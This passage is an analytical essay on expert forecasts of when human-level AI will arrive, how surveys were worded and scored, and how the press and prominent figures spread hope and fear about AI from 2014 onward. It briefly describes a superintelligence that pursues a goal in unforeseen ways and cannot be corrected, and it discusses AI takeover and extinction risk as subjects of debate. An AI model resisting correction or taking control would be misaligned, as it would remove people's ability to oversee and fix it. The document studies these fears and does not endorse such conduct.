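Expert forecasts may have shifted just before the 2010s or in the first years of the decade. Müller and Bostrom published a poll taken at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where 123 people, many of them prominent AI researchers, voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one percent said never, and another 41 percent said in more than 50 years. Seven years later, the median date among the most cited authors was 2050. The apparent change is large and would fit Selman's impression that many researchers had changed their minds by 2014, but the results are hard to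 compare because simulating every aspect of human intelligence is a very demanding goal and the second group was small and different from the first.

The surveys provide little evidence that ordinary AI researchers steadily moved their AGI forecasts earlier during the 2010s. Most told Grace's team in 2016 that the field was speeding up, but researchers whose forecasts already allowed for rapid progress did not necessarily have to change them. Public discussion of AGI could also grow without any change in the typical researcher's view, if people who had always expected AGI soon gained money and attention.

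The sharp change came later, and forecasters did not all shift at once. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* follows a question on Metaculus, a forecasting competition website. The forecast date for a fairly undemanding version of general AI started at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, and then rose by about 15 years. It fell sharply again around April 2022, when Google published PaLM, a language model that used much the same methods as GPT-3 with more computing power. Several forecasters said PaLM had convinced them that companies could keep improving performance by spending more on computing power. Between 2020 and 2022, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who had built a detailed model based on the cost of computing, moved her median forecast from 2052 to 2040, partly because the GPT models had impressed her.

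Researchers surveyed in the summer of 2022 still forecast a date of 2060. ChatGPT came out that November, and by the next survey the forecast had moved to 2047. The timing suggests that many researchers reacted to a product they could use, after keen forecasters had already reacted to the research behind it. However, no survey asked researchers why they had changed their minds, and the many other AI news stories that year may also have influenced them.

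In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that dates had also moved earlier in prediction markets and in models based on computing power. They considered this agreement between methods a stronger signal than any single method. It probably is, but people who answer surveys, bet on forecasts and build models read the same news and often one another's work, so the methods are less independent than they look.

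### Wording, selection and arithmetic

Small changes in a question can move the forecast date by more than the whole shift between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents when high-level machine intelligence would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing, and asked the others how likely it was in 10, 20 and 50 years. The two versions should produce the same forecast, but in 2023 the first gave a 50 percent chance within 17 years and the second within 34. Even 34 years was less than the combined 2022 forecast of 37, so the 2023 shift was almost certainly real, though its exact size is uncertain.

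An even larger gap appeared when the team asked about jobs. Some respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This "full automation of labour" should come at about the same time as HLMI, since an occupation is a collection of tasks. But respondents to the 2022 survey gave it a 50 percent chance by 2164, about a century later than HLMI, and respondents to the 2023 survey gave it the same chance by 2116, about 70 years later than HLMI. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded people of difficulties they had overlooked. Or they may have had no settled opinion and formed one from whatever the question brought to mind. In 2016, only 8 percent of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive.

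Forecasts also varied with where researchers took their first degree. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Seniority and number of citations made no difference. A survey that reached more graduates of Asian universities would therefore produce an earlier date even if nobody had changed their mind.

Bias from people who refuse to take part is harder to correct for. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", and called any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not responded and got three more answers. Two were earlier than the median for their group and one was much later, but three answers are too few to show whether the missing responses skewed the results. Later surveys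 reached more people but had low response rates, such as 15 percent in 2023. Grace and colleagues tried to limit the problem by paying respondents and leaving the subject out of their invitations, and they found no sign of a large bias.

A survey open to anyone interested in AI forecasting is an extreme case of selection. Its median respondent in 2025 expected AI to be better than people at every cognitive task by 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That is 17 years earlier than the date the researchers gave in 2023, and two more years of progress are unlikely to explain all of the difference.

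The headline date depends partly on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes two of the choices involved: how to fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, and how to combine the curves. Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 forecast by their own method and got 2058, three years earlier than the original. They also noted that the usual type of curve assumes HLMI will eventually arrive, which some respondents do not believe. Müller and Bostrom similarly left "never" answers out of their averages, which excluded 4 percent of the answers about the 50 percent date.

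The 2026 panel's date needs an adjustment for the same reason. It applies only if the panel recognises AGI before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. Combining the two answers gives:

Chance by 2050: 80% × 50% = 40%

Chance by 2065: 80% × 75% = 60%

An even chance therefore falls around 2057. This is a rough estimate because it combines the typical answers to two questions, which may have come from different people. The panel had to predict when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after someone builds it, so a date later than the 2023 survey's 2047 doesn't show that experts had become more cautious again.

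The Forecasting Research Institute's panel came to expect more from AI between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The institute asked each time how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 means a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

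### Estimates of the danger

Most of these surveys also asked whether the effects would be good. On average, Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave an 18 percent chance that the long-run impact of HLMI would be an existential catastrophe. The average was 24 percent in the AGI group, which also gave the earliest dates, 18 percent among participants in the philosophy conference, 8 percent among the most cited authors, and 6 percent in the Greek association.

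Later surveys usually report the median estimate. For "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction, it was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and 2 percent in 2019. These figures do not mean that experts became much calmer after 2013, because a minority with very high estimates can raise the average a lot without affecting the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that when Grace's team asked directly about human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment in 2023, the median was 5 percent and the average was 16.2 percent.

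Researchers became less hopeful between 2016 and 2022. The median chance they gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20 to 10 percent, while their forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive hardly changed. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast arrival date moved 13 years earlier, but the average chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent. Expectations about timing and danger therefore did not always move together. Concern was still widespread in 2023, when between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

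Computer scientists already disagreed in 1972 about the risk of machines taking over human affairs. Müller and Bostrom report that in a survey that year, about half of those who answered called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial.

These percentages are even more fragile than the dates. In a 2022 forecasting project that Grace and colleagues cite, AI experts put the median chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent. The organisation behind that project also asked members of the public about human extinction from any cause. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), their median was 5 percent when they answered in percentages, but 750,000 times lower (1 in 15 million) when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of some rare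 events first. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but nobody seems to have tried this version on them.

### How the 2016 forecasts turned out

It is too early to check a forecast for 2061, but in 2016 Grace's team also asked researchers about 32 narrower milestones, many of which the researchers expected within ten years. In February 2023, Levermore (2023) estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of these to be feasible by then, and judged that ten were.

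He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability for each milestone and the result (1 if it happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had divided every wait by 1.5.

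Levermore concluded that the experts had done fairly well, and they did get the overall pace about right. But a score of 0.21 is less impressive than it sounds. Ten of 32 is 31 percent, and someone who gave every milestone a 31 percent chance would have scored:

0.31 × 0.69 ≈ 0.21

That person would have needed to know the overall pace in advance, but nothing about which milestones were easy. Levermore's method was rather hard on the experts, because he rounded most of their probabilities down. Randomly swapping their forecasts between milestones gave a worse score of 0.31, so they had some idea of which milestones would come first, but not a very good one. Progress was faster than they expected in writing and programming, and slower in games and robotics.

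| Milestone | Median date in the 2016 survey | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2019 | Not achieved by early 2023 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | A program beat top professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2022 | Not achieved by early 2023 |
| Write simple Python programs from examples | 2024 | 2021, by Alexander's count |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | 2023, by Alexander's count |
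| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Perfect scores in a comparable contest in 2026 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Proofs of famous open problems in 2026 |

The scoring involves some judgement. Commenting on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a forum copy of Levermore's article, a reader who had been working on a similar project agreed that the experts were well calibrated but would have counted speech transcription as a failure. A member of AI Impacts had also rejected the sorting and Python milestones, because the question required a particular kind of neural network. Without those three, only seven milestones would have been met, fewer than the experts expected.

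The 2022 survey suggests that the earlier success was partly luck. Its respondents put the poker milestone in 2027, although a program had already reached it in 2019. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey closed and, according to Alexander, met five more milestones that researchers had expected to take four to ten years. He suspects that people estimate the number of years from how hard a task sounds, and give much the same number whenever they are asked. If they had done only that, every date would have slipped by six years between 2016 and 2022. The typical milestone slipped by three, so perhaps half of what looked like forecasting was habit, a milder version of what Armstrong and Sotala had found in the old predictions. Oddly, the HLMI date did not slip between the two surveys.

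Experts have continued to underestimate shorter-term progress on some tests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on its panel expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, although the problems change over time and later sets may be harder.

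The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In 2016 researchers thought AI was 34 years away from matching the best entrants in the Putnam contest for university students. In July 2026 several AI systems got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for school students, according to *Hurtling through 2026*. Even in 2023, researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. Three years later, AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis. These proofs do not quite meet the 2016 milestone for publishable theorems, which also required AI to think of the theorems and to do this routinely, but they are much harder than the typical theorem in a good journal.

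### Changes of mind in 2026

The expert panel gave its date of 2050 in the spring, about five months before the first of these proofs. Its members had been sharply divided about such results. Sarma and colleagues report that when experts estimated in 2025 the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, the most confident quarter said at least 81 percent and the least confident quarter said at most 30 percent. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, and its proof shows that the least confident quarter was too cautious about mathematics. It also means that Armstrong and Sotala can no longer use the hypothesis as their best example of an insight that can't be predicted, though hardly anyone had predicted the date of the proof.

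Some people have publicly changed their minds. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited AI's progress in mathematics as a major reason for expecting it to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

Dylan Matthews had changed his mind for broader reasons. As a journalist in 2015, he attended a conference where many people were worried about advanced AI, and wrote that they were being distracted by a technology that did not exist. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he says he was plainly wrong to dismiss them and now takes their stranger predictions seriously, though he still doubts that AI will be running robot factories in the desert any time soon. He now works for the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long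 funded work on AI risk. He also judges the people who were worried partly by those who later became famous. They were right that AI would become very important, but this does not mean that their dates for AGI were right.

Recent track records do not settle the matter either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Both groups had forecast the year's progress about equally well. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. One forecaster with longer timelines, the economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil, had argued that AGI was several decades away. In a debate on Patel's podcast in late November 2026, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, his median date for the full automation of work was 2040.

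## How the press and famous commentators spread hope and fear

Few people outside AI research read surveys of AI experts. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that people without technical training know little about how AI works and depend on metaphors and the opinions of prominent figures. Newspapers published many such metaphors and opinions in the 2010s.

### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

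Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, collected every article the *New York Times* published from 1986 to mid-2016, more than 3 million. They kept the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers read each paragraph and rated how closely it concerned AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future, both on five-point scales. They also ticked any of the specific hopes and fears on a list that the paragraph expressed.

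The share of articles that discussed AI fell at the start of the AI winter in 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Over the 30 years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from the 1980s, and worries about jobs and about machines without ethics also became more common. So did hopes for education and healthcare. One healthcare example is a 2013 article about IBM's Watson helping doctors make diagnoses, a hope that did not last. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988, and many of the later articles that mentioned the problem were about past disappointments.

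The rise began in late 2009, two years before the K computer passed 10 petaflops and three years before AlexNet, so neither can have started it. Fast and Horvitz call its cause unclear. They mention that neural networks had begun to do well again in language and perception, and that the newspaper had run a front-page story about the AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI. The panel, which Horvitz co-chaired, had wanted to reassure people about loss of control. But the story described a group of computer scientists "impressed and alarmed" by progress who were debating whether to limit research, and Fast and Horvitz quote it as an example of growing concern about loss of control.

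The study's measure of optimism combines optimism about AI's progress with optimism about its effects, which need to be distinguished here. A worker could rate a paragraph as optimistic because it reported a breakthrough or because its writer expected AI to improve people's lives. The ratio of two or three to one therefore shows neither that reporters thought general AI was near nor that they expected it to benefit anyone.

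A steady ratio of hopeful to fearful articles can also hide a large change in what readers see. Suppose a newspaper doubles its coverage of AI, and the share of those articles mentioning loss of control triples. Its readers now come across the idea six times as often, even if the ratio stays the same. Something like this seems to have happened after 2009, when hopeful and fearful coverage both grew very quickly.

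The study's most quoted finding, about loss of control, is also one of its weakest. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions in 30 years, fewer than eight a year, so a few articles could change the trend considerably. They also counted a mention if just one of the three workers had ticked it. They tested this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, by checking the ticked paragraphs themselves, and found that 81 percent expressed the concern. Requiring two votes raised this to 100 percent but excluded 41 percent of the genuine paragraphs. If the one-vote rule worked equally well for loss of control, about 44 of the 231 mentions were mistakes. These would matter mainly if they were spread unevenly over the years. That is possible because the workers did all their reading at the end of the period, when talk of dangerous AI was familiar, and they may have noticed it more readily in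 recent articles.

Coverage in one newspaper also doesn't measure public opinion. To check their result elsewhere, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the workers' labels and ran it on every post on the discussion site Reddit that mentioned artificial intelligence between 2010 and 2015. The program was fairly accurate, with a precision of 80 percent in a test on 100 posts. The share of posts about loss of control rose in much the same way as in the newspaper, which suggests that the trend did not come only from the newspaper's editors. But Reddit is not an independent measure of public opinion, since its users spend much of their time discussing the news.

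Fast and Horvitz found a shift in particular worries, but not in the overall balance between optimistic and critical coverage. Later writers have sometimes overstated this finding. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes the study as showing a shift from largely optimistic coverage to more critical reporting.

### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

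Most of the famous warnings came within nine months. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote in *The Independent* that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how a machine far more intelligent than people might behave. It describes how such a machine could be dangerous without hating anyone. People give the machine a goal, it pursues the goal in a way they did not foresee, and they cannot correct the mistake because it is more capable than they are.

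*Superintelligence* became a bestseller despite being dense, and Fisher and Severini credit it with a huge influence on elite opinion. Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Sam Altman and the investor Peter Thiel all endorsed it. In October 2014 Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" and compared developing it to summoning a demon. Hawking told the BBC that December that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Gates said in January 2015 that he was concerned about superintelligence and did not understand why some people were not.

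The same month, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter about AI that was much milder than anything Musk had said. It described large potential benefits, mentioned pitfalls, and asked for more research on making AI systems reliable and beneficial. Many leading AI researchers signed it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) cites this and similar letters as proof of a broad consensus that AI's dangers need attention. The letters are good evidence that thousands of researchers wanted more work on safety. But researchers could sign the 2015 letter without believing that extinction was at all likely, so signing it is weak evidence that they agreed with Hawking.

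Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, used Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 to find out when people began to associate AI with risk. They found that people mostly associated it with existential risk, meaning threats to the survival of humanity, and that this association became popular after the last quarter of 2014, when Musk and Hawking both spoke about the danger.

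Their explanation uses a theory called the social amplification of risk. Scientists, reporters and campaigners pass on a signal of danger, and each can make it stronger or weaker. The public's reaction can then have further effects, such as new laws or a loss of trust in an industry. The signal often comes from an accident, as it did with nuclear power. AI had caused no comparable disaster, and Neri and Cozman conclude that experts' public statements had shaped how people saw its risks more than any event had.

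The timing fits this well, though tweets are a rough measure of fear, because someone who shares a headline about Hawking may be worried, amused or scornful. These men made the idea famous, but it was already circulating before they took it up, as the 2009 newspaper story shows.

### Whether the commentators were experts

Neri and Cozman describe the people who moved public opinion as experts. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) studied many of the same statements from 2014 to 2018 and argues almost the opposite. Hawking was an expert on black holes and Musk on running companies. Galanos calls such people "expanding experts" because they extend the authority earned in one field to another, where their knowledge is questionable. The people who built AI systems were largely absent from the debate.

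In a later thesis, Galanos describes the same pattern across newspapers, popular science and philosophy, and blames it for presenting AI as either the solution to most problems or the end of humanity. The warnings may have helped to sell AI. Galanos borrows an idea from marketing research, that bad publicity can increase sales of a little-known product by making more people aware of it. This is an analogy, not a finding about AI, but it would explain why investment and alarm grew together.

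Critics could fairly say that Hawking, Musk and Gates lacked expertise, but this was a weaker objection to their warnings, because some specialists agreed with them from the start. Hawking's co-authors in May 2014 included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who had co-written the field's standard textbook. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a blog post that collects such specialists' views, includes David McAllester, whose work had strongly influenced the chess computer Deep Blue. McAllester thought it inevitable that machines would one day design better versions of themselves. Reporters could have led with Russell or McAllester, but Hawking was much better known.

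Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, also argues that most AI researchers are themselves the wrong experts, because knowing how to build a system is different from knowing how it might fail. He compares them to experts on cement, who are not necessarily experts on where to put the emergency exits. This is a reasonable point about a field with many narrow specialities, but it also gives him a convenient way to dismiss nearly everyone who disagrees with him. He likens sceptics to people who deny climate change, though he admits that the evidence about superintelligence is weaker because no such system exists to test.

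Galanos also traces the commentators' statements into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Proposals to regulate AI and robots often cited Hawking by name. But in the 2010s, the commentators seem to have had more success in getting governments to mention superintelligence than in getting them to act on it. The White House report of October 2016, for instance, discussed superintelligence but largely set it aside.

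### Hopeful commentators and worries about work

Outsiders and popularisers also spread hope. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, dismissed the singularity in 2014 but predicted that AI would transform the economy quietly, like a public utility. He wrote that the next 10,000 start-ups would take some existing thing and add AI to it. The physicist Max Tegmark, another of Hawking's co-authors, publicly supported the warnings of 2014. His 2017 book *Life 3.0* described the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's vision of a society like ancient Athens, in which robots would do the work that slaves had done and everyone could live in leisure.

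In a 2017 paper, the McKinsey Global Institute noted that forecasts of the AI market's size in 2025 ranged from $644 million to $126 billion. The highest was almost 200 times the lowest, which suggests that the forecasters were not all measuring the same thing, and that a company looking for an optimistic forecast could easily find one.

Fears about work came mainly from a study by two Oxford researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who classified more than 700 occupations by how easily computers could take them over. They circulated it in 2013, and it was already well known when a journal published it in 2017. By 2022 other publications had cited it nearly 9,000 times, and policymakers used it as evidence for regulating AI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh joked that the report had itself been largely automated, because Frey and Osborne had used machine learning to classify the jobs.

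### Overpopulation on Mars

Many AI researchers found the talk of extinction embarrassing or annoying. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, gave the best-known reply in 2015. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars.

Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars implies that people who worry about superintelligence are neglecting real problems for an imaginary one, since nobody has yet set foot on Mars. But overpopulation is an unusually slow danger. Settlers would see it coming for decades and could deal with it when it came. Yampolskiy answers the general objection that superintelligence is too far away by arguing that working out how to make it safe may take even longer than building it. He adds that it might arrive suddenly. If a gradual transition is like the climate warming by a few degrees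 in a century, a sudden one would be like 100 degrees in a week. Nobody knows which is more likely, so Ng's comparison works only for people who already expect a gradual transition.

Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought Bostrom had relied too much on surveys of the wrong people, so he arranged his own. In March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it had honoured for long and significant contributions to the field. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought it would be achieved. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the 80 replies.

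| When superintelligence will arrive | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. On that reading, 92.5 percent of the fellows thought superintelligence was not yet worth worrying about. He published the result in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline saying that the experts did not consider superintelligence a threat to humanity.

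Russell had been one of the 80. He had answered "more than 25 years" and was unhappy to be counted among the unworried. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine. Dafoe and Russell (2016) pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, but not whether it would be dangerous. Bostrom and his colleague Vincent Müller had asked about danger, and more than half of the highly cited researchers who answered them gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be bad for humanity or catastrophic. Dafoe and Russell also noted that Etzioni could have used his own survey figures for the headline that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

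Their main point was that Bostrom's case had never depended on a date. He wrote in *Superintelligence* that his argument did not assume a big breakthrough was close, and he thought the surveys he cited underestimated the chance that AGI would arrive late. A danger more than 25 years away can still be worth preparing for, as with climate change. They also warned against confident denials. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine", and less than a day later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

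Dafoe and Russell clearly had the stronger argument about what the poll showed. Someone who expects superintelligence in 26 years and someone who expects it in 500 would have ticked the same box, and we can't tell from that whether either of them is afraid. Their own figure is not strong either, since it rests on the 29 highly cited researchers who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey. Etzioni's 25 years also seem shorter now than they did then. They end in 2041, and even Ege Erdil, a cautious forecaster, gives 2040 as his median date for the full automation of work.

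In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and noted that he, Dafoe and Russell all agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. Dafoe and Russell had objected in particular to stories about machines that spontaneously become conscious and malevolent. Etzioni told the website Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years. The two sides were therefore closer than their headlines suggested, and disagreed mostly about how much attention a distant and uncertain danger deserved now.

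### The premise that enthusiasts and alarmists shared

Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute over whether AI would bring paradise or extinction received much more attention in these years than a more basic disagreement about whether it would transform society at all. They call people who believe it will "transformationalists", a group that includes Kurzweil, who looked forward to the change, and Bostrom, who feared it. The sceptics are a looser group, whose reasons for doubt range from the philosophy of mind to the economics of productivity.

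Hopeful and fearful transformationalists drew on the same three ideas: technology keeps accelerating, intelligent machines build more intelligent ones, and competition ensures that somebody will press ahead. Fisher and Severini trace these ideas to the science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge. In 2016, Hawking expressed both hope and fear, and made AI sound enormously important either way, when he said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

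Some people who warned about AGI soon set out to build it. Musk and Altman had both endorsed *Superintelligence*, and they founded OpenAI about a year and a half after the book came out. Fisher and Severini argue that believing in a coming transformation creates pressure to get there first. If somebody is bound to build AGI, people who fear careless builders have a reason to join the race. OpenAI's history fits this argument well, but one laboratory is not enough to establish how common this pattern is.

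Fisher and Severini are less convincing when they suggest that Bostrom's use of expert surveys only made old beliefs about the singularity look scientific. About two thirds of the respondents did come from conferences that the surveys' organisers had run, but a much larger 2023 survey of ordinary AI researchers also put human-level AI around the middle of the century.

Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, looked for shared assumptions in 31 influential texts, most of them from the year after ChatGPT appeared. They classed 13 as enthusiastic, 10 as "catastrophist" and 5 as critical of both, while 3 presented several views. Writers with opposite hopes shared several assumptions. They compared human and machine intelligence as if both lay on one scale, and described AI as acting by itself, which hides the people who build and run it. They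 also treated its arrival as so certain or so close that voters had little left to decide. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues chose the texts themselves, so the counts don't measure how common each view was.

Dafoe and Russell's defence of Bostrom clarifies what he and Kurzweil had in common. Both thought superintelligence was likely to come and would change everything, but they disagreed about whether it was close. A reader of a newspaper story about killer robots could easily miss that difference and expect superintelligence sooner than Bostrom did.

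Some critics inside the field were alarmed about AI even though they rejected the idea that machines would take over. In 2016 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru attended the main machine-learning conference and counted six Black people among an estimated 8,500 attendees. She wrote afterwards that she was worried about "groupthink, insularity and arrogance in the AI community", not about machines taking over the world. She and colleagues such as Joy Buolamwini, who showed that face-analysis programs worked worst on women with darker skin, gave the press another kind of AI danger to report, one that did not depend on predictions about future machines.

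### Studies of later coverage

Researchers have studied news coverage of AI far more since ChatGPT. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) cites five studies that found a sharp increase in this coverage in recent years. None of the newer work spans as long a period as Fast and Horvitz did, so nobody has a single consistent measure from the 1980s to the present.

In the largest of these studies, reported in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. They used a program to find the topics, whereas Fast and Horvitz had paid people to look for hopes and fears from a list. The program represented each word as a series of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts were close together, and then looked for clusters.

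One Twitter cluster, labelled "existential risk", had "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out" as its five nearest terms. People evidently discussed utopia and extinction in much the same language. In newspapers, the dystopia cluster was mostly about science fiction, and another combined doomsday with campaigns against autonomous weapons. Most clusters were not about utopia or catastrophe, but about topics such as vacuum cleaners, banking, surgery and customer service. The method is better at showing what people talked about than what they believed, since an article that mocks the singularity uses the same words as one that predicts it.

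The mix of hope and fear also varies by country. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared how often news outlets in different countries reported various kinds of AI risk, and found significant differences for every kind except privacy and security. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* summarises an analysis of Chinese state-aligned media that found national pride and optimism but almost no discussion of risk. The wave of fear that started in 2014 was therefore mainly in the English-speaking press, and nearly all the evidence about it comes from there.

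### From outsiders to insiders

Since 2014, warnings about AI have increasingly come from people who work on the technology, a shift already visible in 2023. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the creators of AlexNet, left Google to speak about the dangers. He, many other researchers and the heads of leading laboratories signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

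This time politicians repeated the warning. Within two weeks António Guterres, the head of the United Nations, cited the scientists' alarm and proposed new international bodies. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, echoed the statement in a speech to the European Parliament that September. In California the Center for AI Safety helped draft a bill that would have required safety tests for the largest models, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue in *AI going rogue?* that this influence is harmful because it draws attention away from damage AI is already doing. They examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including some that depended on machines becoming conscious. Their sample leaves out the books, reports and blog posts where much of the debate has taken place, so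 it may miss the best arguments on either side.

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk surged. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed there, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, but judged current models to be low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. A few days later, Yoshua Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026)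 urged others to leave too.

Galanos's criticism of Hawking and Musk does not apply to these people, because they worked on the systems they were describing. Coxon and Robinson had also seen how their companies made decisions. Their warnings were more specific than Hawking's, since they criticised named companies for what they were already doing, while he had spoken of what full artificial intelligence might do one day.

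Insiders have interests too, but critics disagree about whether these lead them to understate or exaggerate the danger. Yampolskiy expects people in the industry to play it down, as tobacco companies did, because their salaries and share options depend on it. The investor Marc Andreessen suspects some chief executives of exaggerating it so that governments will impose rules that keep out new competitors. His suspicion could apply to an executive who signs a statement about the danger and carries on with the work, but it is hard to apply to a researcher who resigns and tells the public not to trust the company.

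Someone can know today's systems well without knowing what AGI will do. Hubinger's figure was a personal judgement, and colleagues with the same access could reasonably give a very different figure. Hinton once attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists like himself to temperament, and said he worried because he was "mildly depressed".

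## What opinion polls show about public concern

Pollsters began asking the public about dangerous AI in December 2014, the month Stephen Hawking warned that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. The polling company YouGov asked Americans whether they agreed with him. Twenty-seven percent thought full AI probably would end the human race, and 50 percent thought it probably would not. But 78 percent thought scientists were at least somewhat likely to develop full AI some day, and 68 percent thought this was at least somewhat likely to happen in their own lifetimes. So at most about a third of the people who expected full AI agreed with Hawking.

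How worried the public appears depends on what pollsters ask. In early 2016 YouGov surveyed Britons for the British Science Association, and 36 percent said AI threatened the long-term survival of humanity, according to Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016). The same year YouGov asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and only 5 percent picked robots or AI, as YouGov (2023) later reported. Both figures may well be right, because many people will agree that something is a threat when a pollster suggests it, but few of them rank it among the main ones. A larger share of the British Science Association's respondents, 60 percent, expected robots and AI to mean fewer jobs within ten years, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016).

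### The one-off polls of 2014 to 2016

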